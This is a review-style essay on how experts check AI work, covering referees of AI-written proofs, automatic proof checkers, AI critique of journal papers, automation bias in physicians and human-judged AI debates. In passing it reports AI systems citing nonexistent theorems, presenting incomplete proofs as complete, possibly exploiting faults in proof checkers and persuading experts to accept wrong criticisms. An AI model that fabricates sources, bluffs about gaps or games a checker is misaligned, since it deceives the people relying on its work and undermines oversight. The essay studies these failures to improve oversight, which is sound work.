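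Many of the failures were also easy to recognize. Two solutions were attempted proofs of the opposite of the right answer, and at least five of the 22 failed solutions included a statement that they were incomplete. As with grant applications, judges agree more when the items differ widely in quality. Referees could also compare the AI solutions with a human proof, as several of the summaries do. A mathematician checking an AI system's answer to an open problem has no such proof.

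Even so, such effects probably do not explain the whole gap between these results and the near-chance agreement of the AI safety researchers who judged proposals.

### A split verdict and a unanimous one

The debate was about a problem on matroids, structures that generalize the idea of independent vectors. The problem is to determine whether a symmetry of a matroid extends to a larger family of geometric objects built from it. One system's proof depended on a claim about these objects that the system presented as known, citing two works. One of them proves only a special case of the claim, and the other is irrelevant.

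The referees agreed that the claim was not in the literature and that the proof had a major gap. They thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time working out how someone might prove it. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or should be rejected, and the editors rejected it.

So they agreed about what was wrong and were unsure only how hard it would be to repair. Judging that difficulty means predicting the outcome of research nobody has done, much like predicting whether a proposed experiment will work. Someone deciding whether to keep working on the proof needs that prediction, and should expect experts to differ more about it than about the error. It doesn't matter to someone who wants to rely on the theorem, because the proof fails either way.

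In the other, milder disagreement, one referee rated a correct proof in computability theory as needing minor revisions because some of its wording was hard to follow. The second noticed that the proof's overview of its strategy was "at best misleading", but still called the proof essentially flawless because no step depended on the overview.

One unanimous case that was not easy involves a quantity that fluctuates randomly along a line, such as the temperature along a rod, and gets an extra push wherever its value is zero. The question is whether the process has at most one invariant distribution, meaning a distribution over its possible states that does not change over time.

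ChatGPT presented its proof as complete. It correctly showed that an invariant distribution exists, which was already known. To rule out a second, it needed to show that the process, from *every* starting state, has zero probability of reaching any set of states that the known distribution gives zero probability. The published result it cited for this step covers only *almost every* starting state, which leaves out a set that has zero probability under the known distribution. A second invariant distribution could lie entirely within that set, so the proof doesn't exclude it.

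All three referees rejected the solution. The editors noted that a non-expert would find it hard to isolate the error, which was in a step labelled the "key point" in the solution. Another system proved the missing step by a method the human authors had not used, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. The referees could therefore tell a valid argument from an invalid one at the same difficult point, even when the valid one was unfamiliar.

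### Detail in the wrong places

Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems covered routine parts of an argument in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps. The systems sometimes asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain it. One solution included an explanation that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Another had pages on easy material and only a single vague paragraph on the crucial step.

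In the most extreme example, ChatGPT had to prove a theorem in a geometry problem by Larry Guth. It quoted an almost identical theorem, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer in a few lines. The earlier paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but someone who did not know the paper would have had to open it to discover the error.

Referees of human work rely on cues that can mislead them when they read AI writing. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) describe a "smell test" that experienced mathematicians apply to a proof before they check its steps. It works because people with poor mathematical intuition usually also make superficial mistakes, which make readers suspicious. AI developers train models to produce text that resembles correct proofs, so a flawed proof can be free of superficial mistakes.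 Klowden and Tao add that papers in some fields now often exceed a hundred pages, and that referees rely more on the smell test as line-by-line checking becomes harder.

Detail is a similar cue. A person who has worked carefully through the easy steps has probably done the same with the hard ones, since both take effort. An AI system can write out easy steps with almost no effort, so readers can infer little from them about the hard ones.

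A referee can start with the hardest step and look up every citation it depends on. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, one of them faulty, and the referee has time to check five closely. If the referee picks five at random, the chance of including the faulty one is 25%. If the fault is usually in the step that looks hardest, the referee will usually find it by checking that step first. This takes a specialist, because someone new to the field may not know which step is hard.

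Citations deserve attention because the referees reported missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. On a probability problem, ChatGPT and the UCLA team's system both relied on the same two lemmas, and neither lemma appeared in the works they cited for it. The referees found a counterexample to one of the lemmas in the UCLA version. The UCLA system runs on the same underlying model as ChatGPT, so a company that used one to confirm the other's answer would have been falsely reassured.

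Instructions may also encourage a system to hide a gap. ChatGPT's prompt included an instruction not to return "until a complete proof is achieved". No admission of incompleteness appears in the summaries of its five failed solutions, whereas each of the other three systems admitted incompleteness at least once. First Proof scheduled a third batch for August to October 2026, and a benchmark like this can discourage bluffing through its scoring. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and no answer earns 0. If a system estimates that its proof has probability p of being right, its expected score for submitting is 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. With five passes and five failures, ChatGPT would have scored zero on the second batch, the same as if it had submitted nothing.

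### Errors that earlier checks missed

High agreement among referees doesn't show that they found every error. Researchers can test that by checking the same proofs again.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, about half of which nobody had verified. Liu reports that three were withdrawn within days because of a sign error and that 14 were revised. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) then examined 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in its field. Their checking system, OSVerify, found mathematical mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the errors were corrected.

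OSVerify separates finding errors from confirming them. One AI model reads the whole proof, then splits it into progressively smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. A second model classifies each possible error separately as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system repeats this classification several times and rejects the proof if any single error gets enough votes as serious. Nie and colleagues chose this design because they expected a specific suspected error to be easier to judge than a whole proof.

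In one case, OSVerify found an error that both human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. The error was in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. OSVerify also suggested corrections for the three places it affected. Liu helped write both the proof and the paper on OSVerify, and the developers chose which examples to report. The examples show that ordinary review can miss real errors, but they do not show how often OSVerify raises false alarms or misses errors itself.

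Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, deliberately using a weak model to simulate problems beyond a checker's ability. When set to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify caught 58% of invalid ones. Having the same model judge each whole solution 16 times and counting the votes caught 36%.

The benefit for experts depends on how rare valid solutions are. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, c the share of invalid ones the system catches and f the share of valid ones it wrongly rejects, then:

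solutions an expert reads per valid one found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f))

If one solution in ten is valid, an expert with no filter reads ten to find one. Filtering with the voting method reduces this to about seven, and filtering with OSVerify reduces it to about five. Four of those five are still wrong, so the expert has to be able to reject them.

### When the experts' labels are wrong

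Developers also treat experts' verdicts as ground truth when they test automatic checkers. For example, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues built a test from 16 of the First Proof solutions, in which the referees had pointed out 24 errors (*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, 2026). If the referees missed an error, a checker that finds it will seem to have raised a false alarm.

Nie and colleagues looked for such mistakes in another test, Hard2Verify, which contains 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. Mathematicians with PhD-level expertise had labelled every step, and by their labels 42 solutions were entirely correct. Nie and colleagues re-examined all 200 and concluded that five of the 42 were invalid, which a human expert independently confirmed.

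One of the five concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. According to the solution, every cut must then run all the way across, leaving parallel strips. A square cut in half horizontally, with only its bottom half then cut vertically, is a counterexample. The vertical cut ends in the middle of the top piece's lower edge, so only two rectangles have a corner there, but the three pieces are not parallel strips. The rest of the proof depended on the false claim. Another of the five relied on a theorem that does not exist.

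These experts had passed only 5 of 163 invalid solutions, or 3%, whereas the medical referees missed about 70% of planted errors. The experts' task was easier because the proofs were short, they had to judge every step, and one error is enough to reject a proof. The 3% is also a minimum, since the second examination may have missed errors. But the result supports the earlier expectation that the 70% figure would be too pessimistic for short proofs.

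The same five mistakes made up 12% of the solutions the experts had passed, and that share matters more to someone relying on their approval. It rises as valid proofs become rarer. Suppose experts pass every valid proof and 3% of invalid ones. If only 10 of 1,000 proofs are valid, the experts will pass those 10 and about 30 invalid ones, so three-quarters of the proofs they pass will be wrong. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce its 722 manuscripts. Careful selection before experts see the results can improve the reliability of their approvals as much as using better experts can.

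### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can avoid much of this by writing the proof in a formal language and having a program check it. Lean, the best known of these programs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and from results it has already checked. Klowden and Tao estimate that formalizing a proof by hand takes five to ten times as long as writing it the ordinary way. By late 2026, AI systems were writing very large formal proofs themselves.

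In November 2026, the mathematician L. Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. At ten seconds per line, a referee would need about 25 years of full-time work to read it. Lean can check the proof mechanically, unaffected by fatigue or writing style, so referees no longer have to judge whether each step is valid.

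Experts still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the formal statement counts zero as a natural number, then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ is a counterexample. A program will then correctly certify that the formal statement is false, even though the theorem mathematicians intended is true.

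This problem has already caused a dispute. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu reports that other researchers questioned whether the formal statement faithfully expressed the informal one.

Checking a statement is far less work than checking a proof, since an expert needs to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses. But those definitions can be long, and an error in one undermines everything that depends on it. Klowden and Tao mention that someone could subtly alter a definition in a shared library. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) note in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* that AI-written proofs may also exploit faults in the checking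 program. An AI system trained to get its proofs accepted could succeed either way without proving the intended theorem. Experts should therefore write or approve the formal statement, and settle which definitions the system may use, before it starts work.

### What remains for the referee

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a proof can pass a program's check without its result being new or significant. In January 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and another AI system formalized them in Lean. Some of the problems had already been solved, including one that had appeared in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs were valid, but it took a literature search to find out that they were not new.

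Credit can be harder to settle, because the evidence may not be public. In August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates, which don't show where an idea came from. Researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. The First Proof referees recognized the uncredited borrowing from Schwartz's paper because one of them was evidently Schwartz, who found it "pretty shocking" that one solution cited older work on the problem but not that paper.

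Experts often disagree about the importance of a result. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Claude's help, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps. Another team verified it by computer within a day. The counterexample settles the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but according to Liu, experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which remains open. Liu thinks many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would be milestones in their areas if correct. Even if a program verified all of them, someone would still have to decide which ones deserve other mathematicians' time, and nothing in First Proof suggests that referees would agree about that more than journal referees do.

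Most scientific claims cannot be checked this way. A program can verify the sample-size calculation in the immunologist's trial design, and two immunologists should rarely disagree about whether it is right. Whether the trial's patients resemble the people who will eventually take the drug is also a question of fact, but the answer cannot be deduced from axioms. On such questions, the immunologists' level of agreement will probably be closer to that of grant reviewers than to that of the First Proof referees.

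## Scientists judging criticisms written by people and by AI

An AI system can help the expert even when no program can check the answer. In AI critique, a scalable oversight method, an AI system (the critic) lists possible faults in an output, and an expert decides which are real. The immunologist with the trial design would only have to recognize a flaw once the critic had described it, instead of finding it unaided. The method works if the criticisms are good and experts can tell the good ones from the bad.

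*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, a study of reviewers at ICML 2026, cites an early experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws.

### 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers

Kim and colleagues tested both conditions on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The referees' reports and the manuscripts they read are public. Kim and colleagues split each report into individual criticisms. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts, with access to the web and to any code the authors had submitted. Each AI reviewer could make at most five points, with the most important first.

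Forty-five scientists who knew the papers' subfields then spent 469 hours rating the 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had any significance, they decided whether it came with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human referee for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
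|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

On the combined measure in the last column, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the top-rated referee, and the other two AI reviewers did about as well. But a larger share of each AI reviewer's points was wrong. At GPT-5.2's error rate, a review with four points has about a 45% chance of containing at least one error.

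The combined measure probably overstates how well the AI reviewers did. A referee who adds a note about a typo lowers the share of their points that matter, and the five-point limit discouraged the AI reviewers from adding such notes, though Kim and colleagues call it "a stricter bar for AI". Top-rated referees made about ten points per paper and GPT-5.2 about four, so an author got about five fully good points from the top-rated referee and between two and three from GPT-5.2. The AI criticisms also had a distinctive layout that let the scientists recognize them, so the scientists' opinions of AI may have affected the ratings.

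The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers, made in 54 comments, was that they did not know what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that CERN keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to share it. Another 37 comments said that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, although the paper describes the correction and gives an equation for it.

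The AI reviewers were better at tedious checks. GPT-5.2 read the code for a physics paper and noticed that the central formula differed between the text and the algorithm. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long.

### How far the scientists agreed about the criticisms

Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The last two columns give kappa separately for criticisms by human referees and by AI.

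| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa, all | Kappa, human criticisms | Kappa, AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Even when reviews were split into single criticisms, the scientists agreed much less than the First Proof referees did. They did agree fairly well about which AI criticisms were wrong. If both raters used the label "incorrect" equally often, these figures imply that when one scientist called an AI criticism incorrect, the other agreed about 54% of the time, compared with only about 20% for human criticisms. The AI reviewers' mistakes may have been easier to confirm, since anyone can check whether a paper contains an equation. Each AI criticism also made one explicit claim, whereas it can be hard to tell exactly what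 a referee's paragraph is claiming.

The scientists agreed less about how significant a criticism was. Even when both accepted a criticism as correct, they rated its significance differently about 40% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether AI models could rate criticisms as the scientists did. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other. But the scientists judged so many criticisms correct that a rater who called every one correct would have agreed with them about 89% of the time. The model's high agreement is therefore not evidence that it can identify incorrect criticisms.

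### Why faults add up and verdicts do not

Kim and colleagues also measured how often reviewers made the same point, meaning they found the same fault in the same part of the paper. They had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms and corrected the results for its error rate, which they estimated from 164 pairs labelled by hand. About 3% of pairs from two human referees matched, compared with 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers.

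These percentages are shares of all possible pairs of criticisms, so they depend on the length of the reviews. Two referees who make the same ten points produce 100 pairs, of which only ten match (10%), while two identical four-point reviews match on 25% of pairs. The AI reviews were shorter, which raises their figure. Matches per criticism are a fairer measure. A typical human criticism had about 0.3 matches in another referee's report (3.4% of roughly nine points), and a typical AI criticism had about 0.9 in another AI's review (21% of roughly four). By this measure, the AI reviewers repeated one another about three times as much as people did, not seven times. Some of the repetition may come from the AI reviewers' identical instructions.

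On average, 26% of one referee's criticisms also appeared in another referee's report. If each referee makes nine criticisms and the overlap is random, two referees will make about 16 different criticisms and three will make about 21.

This makes extra referees useful even when their verdicts conflict. A company can make only one decision about a trial design, so one immunologist's approval and another's rejection partly cancel out. But if one notices that the dose is too high and the other that the trial excludes older patients, the company can fix both faults.

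Low overlap also suggests that referees miss a lot. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. By the same logic, if a referee repeats 26% of another's points, each has found about 26% of all the points that referees might raise, close to the 29% to 33% of planted errors that the *BMJ* referees found. Three referees together would find about 59%. The true shares are probably lower, because referees are more likely to agree on obvious points. But some criticisms are matters of taste, so a referee who doesn't raise them hasn't necessarily missed a fault.

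One AI reviewer made 27% of a given referee's points, about as many as a second human would. Three AI reviewers together made 46%, about as many as two independent ones would have made. Three independent ones would have made 61%. The pattern was the same for the referees' best criticisms. One AI reviewer made 36% of them and three made 59%, while three independent ones would have made 74%. The three reviewers were models from different companies, and several runs of one model would probably add even less.

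Of the points the AI reviewers made, 26% were ones that no human referee had raised. The scientists rated 82% of these new points correct, and 48% passed on the combined measure, which is about one passing new point for every two AI reviews. That is a modest gain for a paper that already has three referees, but a company with one expert should gain more, because that expert will have missed more.

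### What reviewers did with AI help

Conferences have given reviewers AI help on a large scale, though none has tested whether it makes their verdicts more accurate. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at ICLR 2025. The organisers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for AI feedback, and 18,946 received it. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 suggested how to make vague comments more specific, pointed to passages that might answer a reviewer's question and flagged rude remarks. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

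Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, although Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews that adopted most of the suggestions. Average scores changed by about the same amount in both groups. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

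That is not surprising, because the designers had told the system to improve the reviewers' existing points and not to suggest new ones. The trial is good evidence that AI can make a review clearer, but it did not test AI critique. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the same conference and found that they welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgment. This hints at how experts might receive AI critique.

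AAAI showed authors and committee members AI reviews, without scores or recommendations, alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system wrote all the AI reviews in under a day, for less than a dollar each. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated AI reviews higher than human ones for finding technical errors (by 0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2) and for raising points they had not considered (by 0.61). They also thought that AI reviews made more technical errors and put more emphasis on minor issues.

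Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The others did not necessarily ignore the AI review, since a reviewer who already wanted to reject a paper had no reason to change that evaluation after reading about another flaw. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether decisions improved.

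Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors planted in published papers. It found 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of errors about a paper's significance. One stage of the system had found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review omitted some of them. Similarly, the most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly.

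### When the critic is wrong

Experts have to reject a critic's mistakes as well as accept its valid criticisms. Most experiments on this come from medicine and use AI diagnoses or answers to medical questions rather than criticisms, but the expert still has to decide whether to change a judgment because of an AI system's output.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong switched to a correct AI answer 64% of the time, and those who had been right switched to a wrong one in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

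Before giving a final answer, each physician judged whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When the AI was wrong but physicians thought its sources supported it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they thought no source supported it, they did so in 2 of 25. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read the sources more generously. Still, this is a warning for AI critique, because a good critic also quotes evidence for each point. The scientists in the *Nature* study thought that GPT-5.2 supported its correct and significant criticisms better than the top-rated referees supported theirs. If its wrong criticisms look just as well supported, experts may accept too many of them.

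Other studies found larger and smaller effects. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which may have encouraged trust.

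At the other extreme, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that AI help reduced accuracy in only 0.6% of observations in a randomized trial. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, so pathologists had few chances to be misled. In 12 of those 120 observations (10%), they adopted the AI's error and did worse as a result. A low rate of harm may therefore reflect the AI's accuracy more than the experts' ability to resist its errors.

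Knowing how AI systems work does not seem to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that randomly assigned physicians to receive AI advice with or without errors. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a university talk about what appears to be the same trial, reports that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower among physicians who received the flawed advice. Part of that gap may exist because the error-free advice helped the comparison group.

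It is unclear whether time pressure makes matters worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes earlier findings as inconsistent and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Effort does seem to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a criticism can take more effort than accepting it, since the expert may have to search the whole paper for the passage that refutes it.

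### Which weaknesses AI critique can repair

AI critique should help most with missed errors. Suppose an expert alone finds 30% of the serious errors in a long output, a critic finds 70%, and the expert accepts 64% of the correct criticisms about errors they had missed, as the physicians did with correct answers. If the expert and the critic miss errors independently, the expert will end up with

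1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.70 × 0.64) ≈ 0.61

or about 61% of the errors. A plausible range is 45% to 75%. The gain would be smaller if the critic and expert tend to find the same errors, or if the critic is the same model that wrote the output and misses its own mistakes.

How long an expert needs to judge a critic's points depends on how many it makes. At the scientists' pace of nine and a half minutes per criticism, a list of four would take about 40 minutes, while the 51 or so comments per paper that GPT-5.5 made in Litvak's test would take about eight hours. A shorter list takes less time but misses more. In an automated test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made 27% of the referees' best criticisms when it could list five points and 42% when it could list fifteen. To save time without missing much, a critic has to put the serious faults first, and the AAAI reviewers complained that the AI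 often did not.

Critiques will probably do little to resolve disagreements that come from experts' differing standards. If a critic points out that a chatbot's answer doesn't disclose that an AI wrote it, a psychiatrist who cares about disclaimers has probably noticed already, and one who doesn't care about them will still approve the answer. The scientists' disagreement about significance suggests the same. Experts who receive a critique will probably still rate overall quality with a single-rater reliability of 0.2 to 0.4, unless the critique sways them all in the same direction.

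Such a shift would be deference, and adding experts does not reliably correct it. Suppose three experts read the same wrong criticism and each has a 35% chance of accepting it, the rate at which physicians gave up correct answers. A majority will accept it 28% of the time. If a persuasive citation raises each expert's chance to 65%, a majority will accept it 72% of the time, so the panel does worse than one expert.

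Chanda and colleagues asked physicians for their own verdicts first, and the physicians still gave up correct answers, so this step alone is not enough to prevent the problem. It does let a company see which verdicts the critic changed. The company could also slip some false but well-supported criticisms into the list and count how many each expert accepts.

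## Debate, and training on an unreliable judge's verdicts

An expert who reads an AI critique sees only the case against an output and may accept a wrong objection. In debate, a second AI system answers the objection. Irving and others proposed the method in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

### How a debate works

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a format that several later experiments share. Two copies of an AI model receive a question with two possible answers, and each must defend one. In each of three rounds, both write an argument at the same time, having read only the arguments from earlier rounds. A judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer.

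A human judge gives a verdict at the end of the debate. A company can use the verdict to settle the question, or to train the system by rewarding the debater whose answer the judge picked. If judges tend to pick the truth, this should teach the system to find true arguments. In a debate about the AI-written trial design, one system might argue that the dose is too high while the other defends it. The immunologist would then have to judge the dose instead of all twenty pages, but the outcome would depend on judging the dose correctly.

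### Experiments from 2022 to 2025

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people questions about a text they had not read in full, and gave them one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), much the same team found that adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either.

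Longer debates about a hidden text worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Judges were correct 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with a person. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. When AI models replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were about equally accurate after debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

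Khan and colleagues used stronger AI debaters, and their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for consultancy and 60% with no help. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. The judges were non-experts only because they could not see the story the questions were about, and the debaters could show them verified quotations from it.

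An immunologist can read the whole trial design, so that result may not carry over. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence. They also cite a 2024 Google DeepMind study in which debate had little or no effect when weaker AI models judged stronger ones and nothing was hidden from the judges.

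Two studies tested people without relying on a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of factual disputes were right 70.1% of the time, and debate did better than consultancy. But consultancy is easy to beat when the experimenter forces the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a stronger baseline, in which people freely consulted a strong model that gave its own opinion. None of the forms of assistance it tested beat that baseline overall.

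### Ten discoveries and 507 judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest human experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. One pair was about whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or funded research into them and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words.

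The judges were 507 people recruited online, although the results tables cover only 493. Each first chose between two general beliefs about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build one. Carro and colleagues kept the number of people holding each belief roughly equal. Participants then picked one of the two specific statements, read a single debate or questioned one AI consultant, and picked again. One group answered a different question about the same topic the second time, to test whether what they had learned carried over.

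| What people did | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Read a debate before talking to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
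| Read a debate before talking to two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |

Carro and colleagues emphasize the statistically significant rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, but this is partly due to the low starting point. With 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, or than the 48.8% after consultancy. Three of the groups read a debate and then answered the same question again before talking to anyone, so their results can be combined. Of these 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. Debate corrected 58 people and misled 25. The final figure is well above chance, but these judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

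Most of the gain came from people who had started with the wrong general belief. In the group that only read a debate, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among these people and from 62% to 70% among those who had started with the right belief. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate, while debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68. Confidence after a debate did help predict accuracy, since people who put theirs at 75 or more were right 74% of the time.

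Some participants then discussed the debate with other people for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but they became more confident. Similarly, discussion brought members of each NIH panel into agreement without making the panel more consistent with other panels. Combining independent answers worked better than discussion. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy expected of three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%.

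### Mixed panels and AI judges

In the mixed protocol, each person joined a chat with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, and wasn't told that they were AI. Accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also used the two AI models as judges, instructing one to hold the true general belief and the other the false one. Debate raised the first model's accuracy from 84% to 99% and the second's from 22% to 33%, but both lost most of the gain in the chat, ending at 88% and 24%. The models agreed with each other in only about a third of the rooms, both before and after. People who began with the wrong belief ended at 42% accuracy, so they were easier to correct than a model told to hold it.

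Carro and colleagues also tested eight AI models as judges without giving them any belief. After debate, accuracy rose for two models and fell for six, but only two of these changes were statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72% to 48%. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second.

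The contrast in the paper's title refers to improvement in accuracy rather than final accuracy. The AI models already knew many of the facts, and all except Gemma ended up about as accurate as the people or more accurate. Debate may help most when it tells judges something they did not know.

### Debate as a source of training labels

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate produces better labels for training. An AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judge labelled it correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, only the model that wrote the solution argued for it. The judges could see everything, and the researchers could check the labels against tests or answer keys.

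Debate improved the labels for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

The successful pairs differed from the others in having a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and a judge that checked the critic's claims. Without a critic, one of the unsuccessful judges worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and mostly summarized what the critic had written. There were only five pairs, so these conditions are a plausible explanation and not an established rule.

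Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairs, removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. For labelling, a single AI critique may therefore help almost as much as a full debate.

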